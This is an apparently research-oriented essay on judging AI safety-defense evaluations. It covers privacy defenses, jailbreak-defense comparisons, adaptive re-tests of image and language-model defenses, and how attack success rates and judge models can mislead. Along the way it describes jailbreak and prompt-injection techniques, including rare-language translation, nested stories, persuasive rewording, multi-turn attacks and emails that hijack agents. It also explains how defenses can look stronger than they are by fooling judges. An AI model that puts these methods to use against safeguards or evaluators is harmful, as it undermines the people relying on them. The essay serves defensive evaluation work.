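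McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that they covered only equations related to fluids, and only problems where the solver works forward from known conditions. They also acknowledge that they have evidence, but not proof, that negative results go unreported. They emailed each paper's authors and got 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven replies agreed with the ratings, six disagreed and two added information. In response, McGreivy and Hakim changed six ratings and one reproduction.

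The 79% figure can't be applied to safety defenses. Standard solvers have had decades of development, and anyone can measure a solution's error, so a weak baseline is fairly easy to spot. There is no agreed best method for defending against jailbreaks, and how well a defense works depends on the attacker. Nobody seems to have done a similar count for defense papers, so the share could be higher or lower.

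The two rules carry over much better. For defenses, they mean comparing at an equal false refusal rate, rather than equal accuracy, and against the strongest available rival, rather than an efficient standard method. McGreivy and Hakim also warn against comparing a specialized solver with general-purpose software, which has to work on many other problems. A filter trained on attacks like those in the test has the same advantage over a general-purpose filter. A reader can check the abstract in a few minutes by finding the baseline it mentions and looking through the tables for a stronger one.

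They also recommend reporting how many times a new solver would have to be used before the savings from its speed covered the cost of building it. The same calculation suits defenses that need training. If training a defense costs $10,000, and it saves a tenth of a cent per message compared with running a separate filter, it pays for itself after ten million messages. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a small company's internal tool might never reach it.

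### Privacy defenses and a neglected baseline

The closest audit in machine learning security concerns privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in a model's training data. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defenses against such attacks that were supported by experiments instead of mathematical proof. The original evaluations had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten because they used weak attacks and overlooked the records most at risk. According to *Paper highlight*, a blog post about the audit, authors "dutifully run some attacks on their models", and the numbers "typically look pretty good".

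The evaluations had also avoided a practical comparison with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. DP-SGD limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise. In return it gives a proven limit on every membership attack, which depends on a number called ε. Leaving out a small correction, the limit is:

share of members correctly identified ≤ e^ε × share of non-members wrongly identified

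If ε is 1, an attack that wrongly identifies one in 1,000 non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 0.27% of members. If ε is 7 or more, the limit for the same attack exceeds 100%, so it doesn't constrain the attack.

DP-SGD needs a lot of noise to reach a small ε, and the lost accuracy can make it seem impractical. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr instead tuned this well-known method to a practical level of accuracy, accepting an ε so large that the formal guarantee was meaningless. None of the five defenses could compete with the tuned version.

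*Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) later repeated the finding without objection and concluded that DP-SGD is a reasonable defense when set for a practical balance of privacy and accuracy. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) tested four attacks against DP-SGD at several noise levels, including one with ε above 100,000. When much more noise brought ε down to between about 6 and 9, all four attacks performed close to random guessing.

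*DIME* (2026), which introduces a stronger attack on image generators, found the same for five attacks at ε of 1, 4 and 10. It calls DP-SGD an "effective, complete defense". At an ε of 10 the formal guarantee is very weak, so it accounts for almost none of the protection that *DIME* measured. But the paper's only baseline was the same model trained without DP-SGD, so the test can't show whether another defense would have done as well.

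The main reservation is about accuracy. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) also found that DP-SGD stopped every attack tested, but it significantly reduced an image classifier's accuracy, even with a low noise setting. The loss came when the clipping norm, which limits each record's influence, was high. DP-SGD scales its noise to that limit, so a low noise setting can still add a lot of noise. The result shows how bad the baseline can look without tuning, which is consistent with Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr's claim about a well-tuned version. Private training may also have its own reproducibility problems, which have received little attention according to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025).

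### Jailbreak defenses under one protocol

A reader can avoid many of these problems by looking for a paper that tests several defenses in the same way and doesn't promote any of them. Two such papers appeared in 2026.

*CASCADE* began with 19 attacks, kept five that worked well on undefended models, and ran them against its defenses on the same 100 requests. Each attack had the same number of tries with a defense as without. The paper found no single best defense, but some combinations offered a good balance between blocking attacks and preserving answer quality. WildGuard, a filter with 7 billion parameters, reduced the attack success rate by 79.9% when it screened prompts. Adding the tiny Prompt Guard 2 increased the reduction to 86.7%, and answer quality fell by 9.6% with or without it. Adding a perplexity filter to a set of three other filters increased the reduction only from 94.2%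 to 95.4%, while the loss of quality grew from 9.9% to 11.5%.

The cuts in ASR come from Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but the losses in quality come from three other models. The main tables therefore never show both effects of a defense on the same model, although the later test on two newer models does.

The second paper, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested five defenses against 13 attacks on two older open models. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", and this is a different survey from the one by Mia and colleagues.) The defenses were Hidden State Guard, which looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activations; CircuitBreaker, which retrains the model; Llama Guard, which is a separate filter; Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers; and the self-reminder. The table shows the average relative reduction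 in ASR over the 13 attacks, along with two of the drawbacks.

| Defense | Reduction on Mistral 7B | Reduction on Llama 3 8B | Extra tokens | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 3.2 s |
| CircuitBreaker | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0.2 s |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 29.7 s |
| Self-reminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | 1.4 s |

The self-reminder came last on Mistral and almost tied for first on Llama. Differences in how often attacks succeeded without a defense don't explain this. One attack, LLM-Adaptive, succeeded 91% of the time on undefended Mistral and 97% on undefended Llama, yet the self-reminder cut its success by 16% on Mistral and 96% on Llama. Xu and colleagues think the reminder was less effective on Mistral because Mistral had weaker safety training. Whatever the reason, a new defense could easily beat this simple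 alternative on Mistral but struggle to match it on Llama, so researchers need to test the alternative on every model they use.

Aligner was by far the slowest of the five defenses, and CircuitBreaker had a higher average on both models with almost no overhead. But on Mistral, Aligner was the most effective defense against ActorBreaker, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Aligner cut that attack's success by 65%, compared with 32% for Hidden State Guard.

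Hidden State Guard's first place may also depend on how often it refuses harmless requests. Xu and colleagues found that it had little or no effect on accuracy in mathematics, logic and question answering, but those tests don't show how often it refuses harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Without false refusal rates for the five defenses, a reader can't tell whether Hidden State Guard would still come first if all five had the same rate.

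## Checking which attacks the defense faced

Both 2026 comparisons ran every defense against the same attacks. That makes the comparison fair, but the attacks could still be easy to stop. *CASCADE* kept attacks that worked well on undefended models, and other attacks might work better against defended ones.

In the invented results table, Attack 1 is the best attack on every undefended model and on none of the defended ones. A team that could test only one attack would probably pick Attack 1.

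| Attacks counted | Mean ASR without the defense | Mean ASR with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 only | 60% | 22% |
| All four, averaged | 41.7% | 27.5% |
| The best attack on each model | 60% | 36.3% |
| The best attack on each request | 60% to 100% | 36.3% to 88.7% |

A security claim is about the strongest attacker the threat model allows, and the third row comes closer to measuring that attacker's success rate than the second. An average is also easy to lower without improving the defense. Adding a fifth attack that never works would reduce the 27.5% to 22% but leave the 36.3% unchanged.

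The last row is the ensemble ASR, for which a printed table gives only a range. Researchers who propose a defense have the individual results and could report the exact figure, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommended in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

All four rows still depend on which attacks the authors chose to run, and that choice can affect the results more than any other part of the configuration. Two 4-bit versions of the same model differed by about 40 points in tests by Evertz and colleagues, while changing the attack has changed some defenses' results by 90 points.

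### Re-tests of image defenses

The habit of re-testing defenses began with image classifiers, where the usual score is accuracy under attack, so higher is better.

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a mathematical proof. Six failed completely and one failed partly. These seven hid the signal that standard automated attacks rely on but did not remove the weakness. The other two, which both trained the classifier on attacked images, held up as well as claimed.

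One paper on a defense that later failed dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The best attack it reported left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to mount a stronger one, and accuracy fell to zero. Another paper combined a new defense with training on attacked images and reported 80% accuracy. In the re-test, the combination got 30%, while the training alone gets about 50%, so adding the new defense lowered accuracy.

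Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested 13 defenses from three leading conferences. Almost all had already faced attacks described as adaptive, but all 13 failed the new tests. The developers of 12 defenses accepted that the new attacks worked, and those of the remaining one did not reply.

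In many of the original tests, researchers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without working out what to change for the new one. The word "adaptive" in a paper is therefore weak evidence that the attack was tailored to the defense. An account of how the attack was changed for that defense, and which attempts failed, is better evidence. A complicated attack isn't a good sign, since the attacks that succeeded in the re-test were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

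Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defenses they picked, but this doesn't give a failure rate for the field because they picked defenses that illustrated different ideas. They did so before knowing which would break, and they reported every one. Even if the 13 had been a random sample, up to about 21% of such defenses could still be sound, by the exact version of the rule of three. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some of the techniques may have merit, though a strong adaptive test would have to show this.

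### Signs of a weak attack

Sometimes a paper's own results show that its attack was badly run. Athalye and colleagues list several checks. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs. Allowing larger changes to the input should raise the success rate, and with no limit on the changes, the attack should always succeed. If the results fail any of these checks, the attack probably got stuck and made the defense look stronger than it is.

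Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defenses, gives an extreme case in the 2024 post. The paper with the impossible 60% accuracy also reported that its classifier was 83% accurate without an attack and 94% accurate under attack, so the paper's attack was less effective than leaving the images unchanged. Carlini broke the defense, then broke each of its two revisions by changing one line of code.

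Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had started to treat the 2018 checklist as a sufficient test. The checklist misses some defenses that obfuscate gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had warned it might.

The same reasoning applies to language models. The attack success rate shouldn't fall when the attacker gets more attempts or learns how the defense works. A paper is also more convincing if it reports some conditions under which its defense fails, because success rates of zero throughout could come from a strong defense or from an attack too weak to beat any defense.

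### The re-test of language model defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 language model defenses and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them. Earlier reports had put the rate near zero for most of the 12.

For each defense, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. This is fair because a real attacker would choose the same way, whereas a defense paper that picked attacks to favor its own result would be cherry-picking. They also read through the successful attacks to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring program.

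The re-test doesn't show which of the 12 defenses is best. Each one ran on the benchmarks from its own paper, some with extra ones added, and Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers may not be comparable. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be beaten, not how hard that would be. Their results are good evidence that the near-zero figures were wrong as statements about security, but much weaker evidence that the defenses make no difference to an attacker with little time and computing power.

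If these re-tests had failed to break the defenses, that would have been weaker evidence than their success. On some of the tests, human contestants got past every defense while an automated attack sometimes failed. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise authors to spend time attacking their own defense by hand, since they are often best placed to know its weaknesses, and to release it in a form that others can easily attack.

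### Known attacks and the attacker's costs

A static test is still worth running. If old, public attacks get through, they are enough to show that the defense has failed. A good result shows that the defense stops people who copy known attacks, and there are presumably many such people. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though every filter they tested failed against a determined attacker.

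Some people argue that a defense is worthwhile even if it only makes attacks harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a public report on how the company tested the model, makes a version of this argument. The company gives its test attacker many attempts at scenarios the attacker has practiced on. Real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting, and they are more likely to be noticed with each further attempt.

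The argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a defense lowers the chance that one attempt succeeds from 60% to 6%, and attempts are independent. The attacker now needs about 17 attempts on average instead of fewer than two. If attempts are nearly free, that hardly matters. But suppose the company closes the attacker's account after a share *q* of failed attempts. Then:

chance of success before the account closes = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

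where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If *q* is one half, the defense lowers this chance from 75% to 11%. With no monitoring, *q* is zero and a patient attacker always gets through, with or without the defense. An attacker who can open new accounts cheaply is in nearly the same position.

Athalye and colleagues reject the argument that a defense is more robust because breaking it takes more computation, if the amount is still small. They write that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but not if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in a day.

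An attacker may also need to find a working attack only once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that a prompt injection that works in one email can go to a thousand inboxes and take over every AI agent that summarizes it. The cost argument is therefore strongest when each new victim requires new work or risk, and weakest when the attacker can search in private and reuse the result. A paper that relies on this argument should measure the cost, since "more expensive" could mean ten cents.

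A defense that makes attacks harder has some value. Willison (2026) discusses an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that was told not to reveal its credentials to anyone who emailed it, and that withstood 6,000 attempts. Willison thinks developers' training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. If the 6,000 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.05%. That limit applies only to similar attempts, and future attackers may use different methods.

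### Attack success by number of attempts

A paper can report part of the attacker's cost by giving the ASR for several numbers of attempts. If every attempt at every request had the same independent chance *p* of success, the ASR after *k* attempts would be:

ASR after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An ASR of 6% for one attempt would become 46% after ten and 99.8% after 100. Real curves usually rise more slowly, because some requests are much harder for an attacker than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%, which nobody could have calculated from the single-attempt rate alone.

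Anthropic's system cards include several such curves for prompt injection. The rows below come from different tests, so only the last two can be compared with each other.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, February 2026 | 17.8% | | | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, fixed attacks, July 2026 | 0.2% | | 2.0% | |
| Opus 5, larger set of fixed attacks, September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | |
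| Fable 5.1, the same larger set, September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | |

The first row comes from VentureBeat, which also reports that safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure to 57.1%. Anthropic's later cards use 14 scenarios for this kind of test. If the February card did too, the two figures are 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the safeguards' entire benefit after 200 attempts came from three scenarios. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

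The fixed attacks in the other rows come from public competitions. In one, described by Dziemian (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Anthropic notes that models the contestants attacked directly tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because the contestants tailored their attacks to them, so it leaves those models out. That makes the comparison fairer, but every remaining score is for attacks that contestants designed against other models.

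Such curves weren't standard practice in spring 2026. In VentureBeat's comparison of four developers, only Anthropic showed how prompt injection success grew with more attempts. OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, Meta used a public benchmark without varying the number of attempts, and Google had published no prompt injection results.

### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

Anthropic also uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In July, it succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the scenarios (32.5%). Anthropic reported the attack success rate both per attempt and per scenario.

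By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker for the same 40 scenarios. The table gives results for models that reason before answering. The "probes" are a safeguard that checks what an agent has read before the agent acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker, share of attempts | Stronger attacker, share of attempts | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios beaten by the stronger attacker, without and with probes |
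|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 and 35 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 and 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 and 36 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 40 and 39 |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst against the stronger attacker, so the earlier attacker's results had been a poor indication of both how the models ranked and how safe they were. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt on Opus 5 by 80%, but did not reduce the number of scenarios in which it succeeded. Which measure matters depends on whether an attacker can make 200 attempts.

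Anthropic treats the stronger test as a stress test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it then faced, which real attackers can rarely do. The rows for the Fable models include responses from an older model, Opus 4.8, because a separate filter passed many of their requests to it. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may partly reflect which requests the filter left for Fable 5.1 to answer, so it isn't a clean measurement of that model alone.

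Even this attacker isn't fully adaptive, because Gray Swan trained the earlier version against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. Anthropic's browser test has the same limit, because the testers developed its attacks against Opus 4.7. None of those attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on, in 110 browser environments with ten attempts at each. Anthropic called the July version of the test "adaptive" but dropped the word in September.

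## Checking how attack success was scored

Two teams can run the same attack on the same defended model, get identical replies and still report different attack success rates (ASRs), because each team has to decide which replies count as successes and how to add them up.

### Seven choices behind one percentage

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the requests used, the number of replies collected for each, the maximum reply length, the sampling temperature, the judge, the threshold at which the judge's score counts as a success, and the rule for combining several attempts into one result.

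The requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 prompts that an earlier comparison of jailbreaks had used as violations of AI companies' policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they found one that a model clearly couldn't answer without breaking OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly fine. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without a jailbreak. On a list like this, a defense can look better by refusing harmless questions, because those refusals lower the ASR.

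Earlier research found that the ASR falls as models write longer replies. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that the longer replies are safer, since adding text to the end of harmful instructions doesn't make them harmless. They suspect that judges make different errors on long replies. A low limit on reply length can cut a reply off before the harmful part. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* allows 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per reply, or 4,096 for reasoning models, to avoid cutting replies short.

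Temperature may affect the measured success rate a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the paper counts attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies from Llama 2 models to each of 100 requests, at each of 49 settings. Except at the highest temperatures, about 20% of individual replies succeeded. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, because the successes were spread over more requests.

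The threshold applies when a judge gives a score instead of a verdict. In StrongREJECT, a widely used set of scoring instructions, a judge model decides whether a reply is a refusal, which scores zero. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is:

score = (*s* + *c* − 2) ÷ 8

A reply rated 3 on both counts scores exactly 0.5, which counts as a successful attack if the threshold is "at least 0.5" but not if it is "above 0.5". Researchers disagree on whether StrongREJECT has an official threshold. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) says the original instructions define none, so it sets its own at 0.5, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) refers to a "released threshold".

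### Any of ten attempts, or the average of ten

Suppose an attacker tries each of five requests ten times, first without a defense and then with one. The judge makes no mistakes.

| Request | Successes in 10 attempts, no defense | Successes in 10 attempts, with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |

The same 100 replies support three quite different claims:

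| Rule for combining attempts | ASR without the defense | ASR with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten attempts | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Any of the ten succeeds | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| All ten succeed | 20% | 0% | 100% |

The average describes an attacker who gets only one try, while the "any" rule allows for repeated tries. An attacker needs only one success, so it's hard to see why a defense paper would use the "all" rule.

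Comparing success rates scored under different rules is worse than scoring them all under one generous rule. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and an established rival, GCG, scored 31%. The first attack got 392 replies to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG got one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A defense paper would make the same mistake by comparing the undefended 100% in the second row with the defended 20% in the first.

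They also gave Llama 2 the 160 prompts above, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, with about 50 tries and a slightly different judge. Most of the others had scored below 60%.

### One attack, 96.0% or 2.7%

In October 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared three ways of scoring eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model. The first, keyword matching, counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase from a fixed list. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between replies, and the third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) over all three models.

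| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (a story within a story) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack puts a request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the model judge. In 31 of 50 final replies, one model, Vicuna, translated the request instead of answering it. Those replies contained no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counted them as successes.

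No method was always the strictest. The classifier gave DeepInception zero on every model, while the model judge gave it 30% to 50%. The study has no human labels for the individual replies, so it can't show which method was right about DeepInception. The model judge, Qwen3-30B, was also used in some of the attacks. It wrote the persuasive rewordings and then gave that attack its highest average score.

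Changing how two attacks on Vicuna were run reversed their ranking. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 replies per request, while DeepInception scored 32% with one. When both got at most five replies, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Part of the change may come from cutting the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. Nobody repeated the runs, so the exact figures could easily shift, but the 82-point change in the gap between the attacks is unlikely to be mostly noise.

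The choice of judge affects the ASR a defense paper reports both with and without its defense. Suppose a defense does nothing except refuse prompts in rare languages. With keyword matching, the paper could report that the defense cut the ASR of the translation attack from 96% to 0%. With the model judge, the cut would be from 2.7% to 0%, and readers would see that the attack had barely worked without the defense. A paper that reported only defended ASRs could also test a useless defense against DeepInception, score the attack with the classifier and report 0%.

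### Errors that change when the defense is on

A judge that makes mistakes doesn't automatically favor the defense. Both *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the ASR that an imperfect judge will report on average:

reported ASR = *h* × true ASR + *f* × (1 − true ASR)

Here *h* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the true ASR fell from 60% to 6%, as in the best cell of the invented results table. A judge with *h* at 90% and *f* at 10% would report a fall from 58% to about 15%, a 74% reduction instead of 90%. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defense, the defense looks less effective than it is.

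A defense can distort the measured attack success rate by changing how often the judge makes errors. Suppose a defense only makes the model open each reply with an apology and a warning, and the attack still works on 60% of requests. If the judge now detects 40% of the real successes instead of 90%, the reported rate falls from 58% to 28%, a drop of about half, even though the defense hasn't stopped any attacks.

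This isn't far-fetched. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier research in which an apologetic opening was enough to change judges' preferences between replies, and warns that a model can look robust just because its style leads a judge to miss harmful replies. If researchers measure *h* and *f* separately for the defended model, they can correct the result:

true ASR = (reported ASR − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

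In the example, (28 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10) recovers the true 60%. To use this calculation, people must label some replies produced with the defense on and some with it off. A hundred replies from each condition would be enough to show a difference as large as the one in the example, provided that enough of them were real successes.

Counting a request as a success if any of many attempts succeeds also increases false positives. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that a judge with a false-positive rate *f* of 1% would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes if it scored 50 attempts at each and its errors were independent. In the paper's own experiment, Llama 2 was given 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When each request was sent once, all three scoring methods gave a success rate of 0%. When each was sent 100 times, keyword matching gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the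 model judge 50%, while an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

### Randomness in the judge

A judge model run at a temperature above zero can give different verdicts on the same reply. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this with four attacks, five open models and, as judges, two sizes of Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard. They counted an attack as successful only if every one of several verdicts was "harmful".

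Requiring ten harmful verdicts from the judge instead of one to count an attack as successful lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in the 11 combinations of attack, model and judge tested. The rate for PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps refining the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at zero, the number of verdicts required made no difference, so the whole drop came from the judge's randomness.

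Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate the ASR, but this is only partly convincing. The stricter rule, which requires ten harmful verdicts in a row, also throws out real successes. A judge that recognizes a certain harmful reply 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row. A defense paper that adopted the rule would therefore report a lower ASR without improving its defense. Setting the judge's temperature to zero is simpler and doesn't favor either the attack or the defense, although the judge can still be consistently wrong.

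The paper's abstract and introduction also don't match its results. The abstract mentions a drop of "up to 30 percentage points" from requiring more than one success, but the largest drop in that comparison is 24 points. The introduction says that raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict ASR by 54 points. In the results, the 54 points are a fall, from 86% to 32%, for one attack under the ten-verdict rule. The account in the results makes more sense, since a more random judge is less likely to return ten identical verdicts.

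At least some of these figures come from a set of ten requests, where one changed outcome can move the attack success rate by 10 points. The confidence intervals in the appendix, however, are calculated for 1,000 requests. If ten is the right number throughout, those intervals are about ten times too narrow. The general finding that a random judge gives unstable results doesn't depend on the number of requests, but the exact figures might.

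### How often judges agree with people

Mu compared six published judges on two sets of replies that people had already labeled. JailbreakQR has 400 replies from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies from one model and leaves out explicit refusals, which makes it harder to judge. Five of the judges ran on the same underlying language model, so differences among them come mostly from their instructions and procedures.

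JADES splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. Its verdicts matched human judgments most often, on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench's classifier, which was trained for this task, reached 88.3% on JailbreakQR. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva. The same researchers built JADES and JailbreakQR, so JADES's lead on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence.

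These figures don't settle which judge to trust, because the same instructions can perform very differently on another language model. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced JailMeter-Eva, reports 80.9% agreement on that set for StrongREJECT run on GPT-4o-mini, compared with Mu's 93.0%. The paper's own judge, also called JailMeter, scored 97.3%, but in Mu's comparison it scored below both JADES and StrongREJECT. A report that StrongREJECT was used is therefore incomplete unless it also names the model behind it.

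Agreement can also hide the direction of the errors. Huang and colleagues report enough detail to work out the ASR that each judge would have given for the same replies:

| Judge | Agreement with people | ASR the judge would report |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 22% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 8% |
| HarmBench's instructions | 79.7% | 34% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% |
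| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 92% |

StrongREJECT and HarmBench's instructions matched human judgments about equally often, but one would give an ASR four times as high as the other. The judge in the fifth row found no successes and still scored 77.9%, because 77.9% of the attacks had failed. A defense paper that reports only its judge's accuracy could be using a judge like that one, so it should also report how many real successes the judge misses.

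*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It collected 6,642 human labels for replies to five attacks on four models and found that four common judges did only slightly better than chance on average. By the paper's counts, people rated just 1,437 of the replies (22%) as harmful, though it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that another judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. One of the attacks also generated up to 10,000 replies per request, giving a judge many chances to make a mistake. So judges seem to do fairly well on an ordinary mix of replies but badly on the borderline ones that a persistent attack produces. Because the study used only flagged replies, it provides little evidence about how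 often judges miss harmful ones, which is the error that makes a defense look better than it is.

Authors can check how much their conclusions depend on the judge by saving the replies and scoring them again. *0%, 45%, or 99%* did this with a stricter judge. The ASRs fell, but the direction of the effect stayed the same for every model and attack, and a panel of four judges also agreed on the direction. *MT-JailBench* (2026) re-scored multi-turn attacks and counted a success only when three judges agreed. The ASR fell most for the attacks originally scored by the most permissive judges.

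### A stricter method, and whom it favors

Davis and colleagues propose a way to make judges less erratic. Instead of asking a model whether a reply answers a harmful request, they ask it what request the reply would answer:

1. A model sees only the reply and writes down the request that its content would satisfy. If the reply has no real content, the attack has failed.
2. A model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
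3. A model compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original, or neither.
4. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

They tried the method with three small judge models. When they asked each judge only whether the reply complied, the attack success rate of I-GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string to the request, was 6%, 10% or 88%, depending on the judge. With the new method it was 48%, 36% or 42%, a spread of 12 points instead of 82. Each judge also helped steer the attack, so these were separate runs with different replies. Some of the spread may therefore reflect real differences in how well the attack worked.

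The method almost never scores a refusal as a success. But its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 on replies that gave substantial help and 0.52 on incomplete answers. On one of the labeled sets, a simple check for refusal phrases at the start of the reply did about as well overall. All the judges had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might miss less.

Davis and colleagues call the method conservative because it tends to underestimate the ASR. Underestimating is conservative in a paper about an attack, but in a defense paper it hides successful attacks and makes the defense look better. They warn against using the method alone to certify a model as safe. A defense paper should pair it with a judge that tends to overestimate the ASR.

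### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be flawed at any sample size. Comparing success in any of 392 replies with success in a single reply fails for the same reason.

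The second condition is that each attack success rate (ASR) validly measures what it is meant to measure. In their example, attacks actually succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but catches 90% and flags 30% on the second. They also cite a real case in which an attack's ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge, reversing the order.

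Using the same judge for both systems is therefore not enough, nor is it strictly necessary, since two different judges could both be accurate. Checking the second condition is laborious because it requires human labels for each system and attack, and few papers would fully meet it. Checking the first requires only careful reading.

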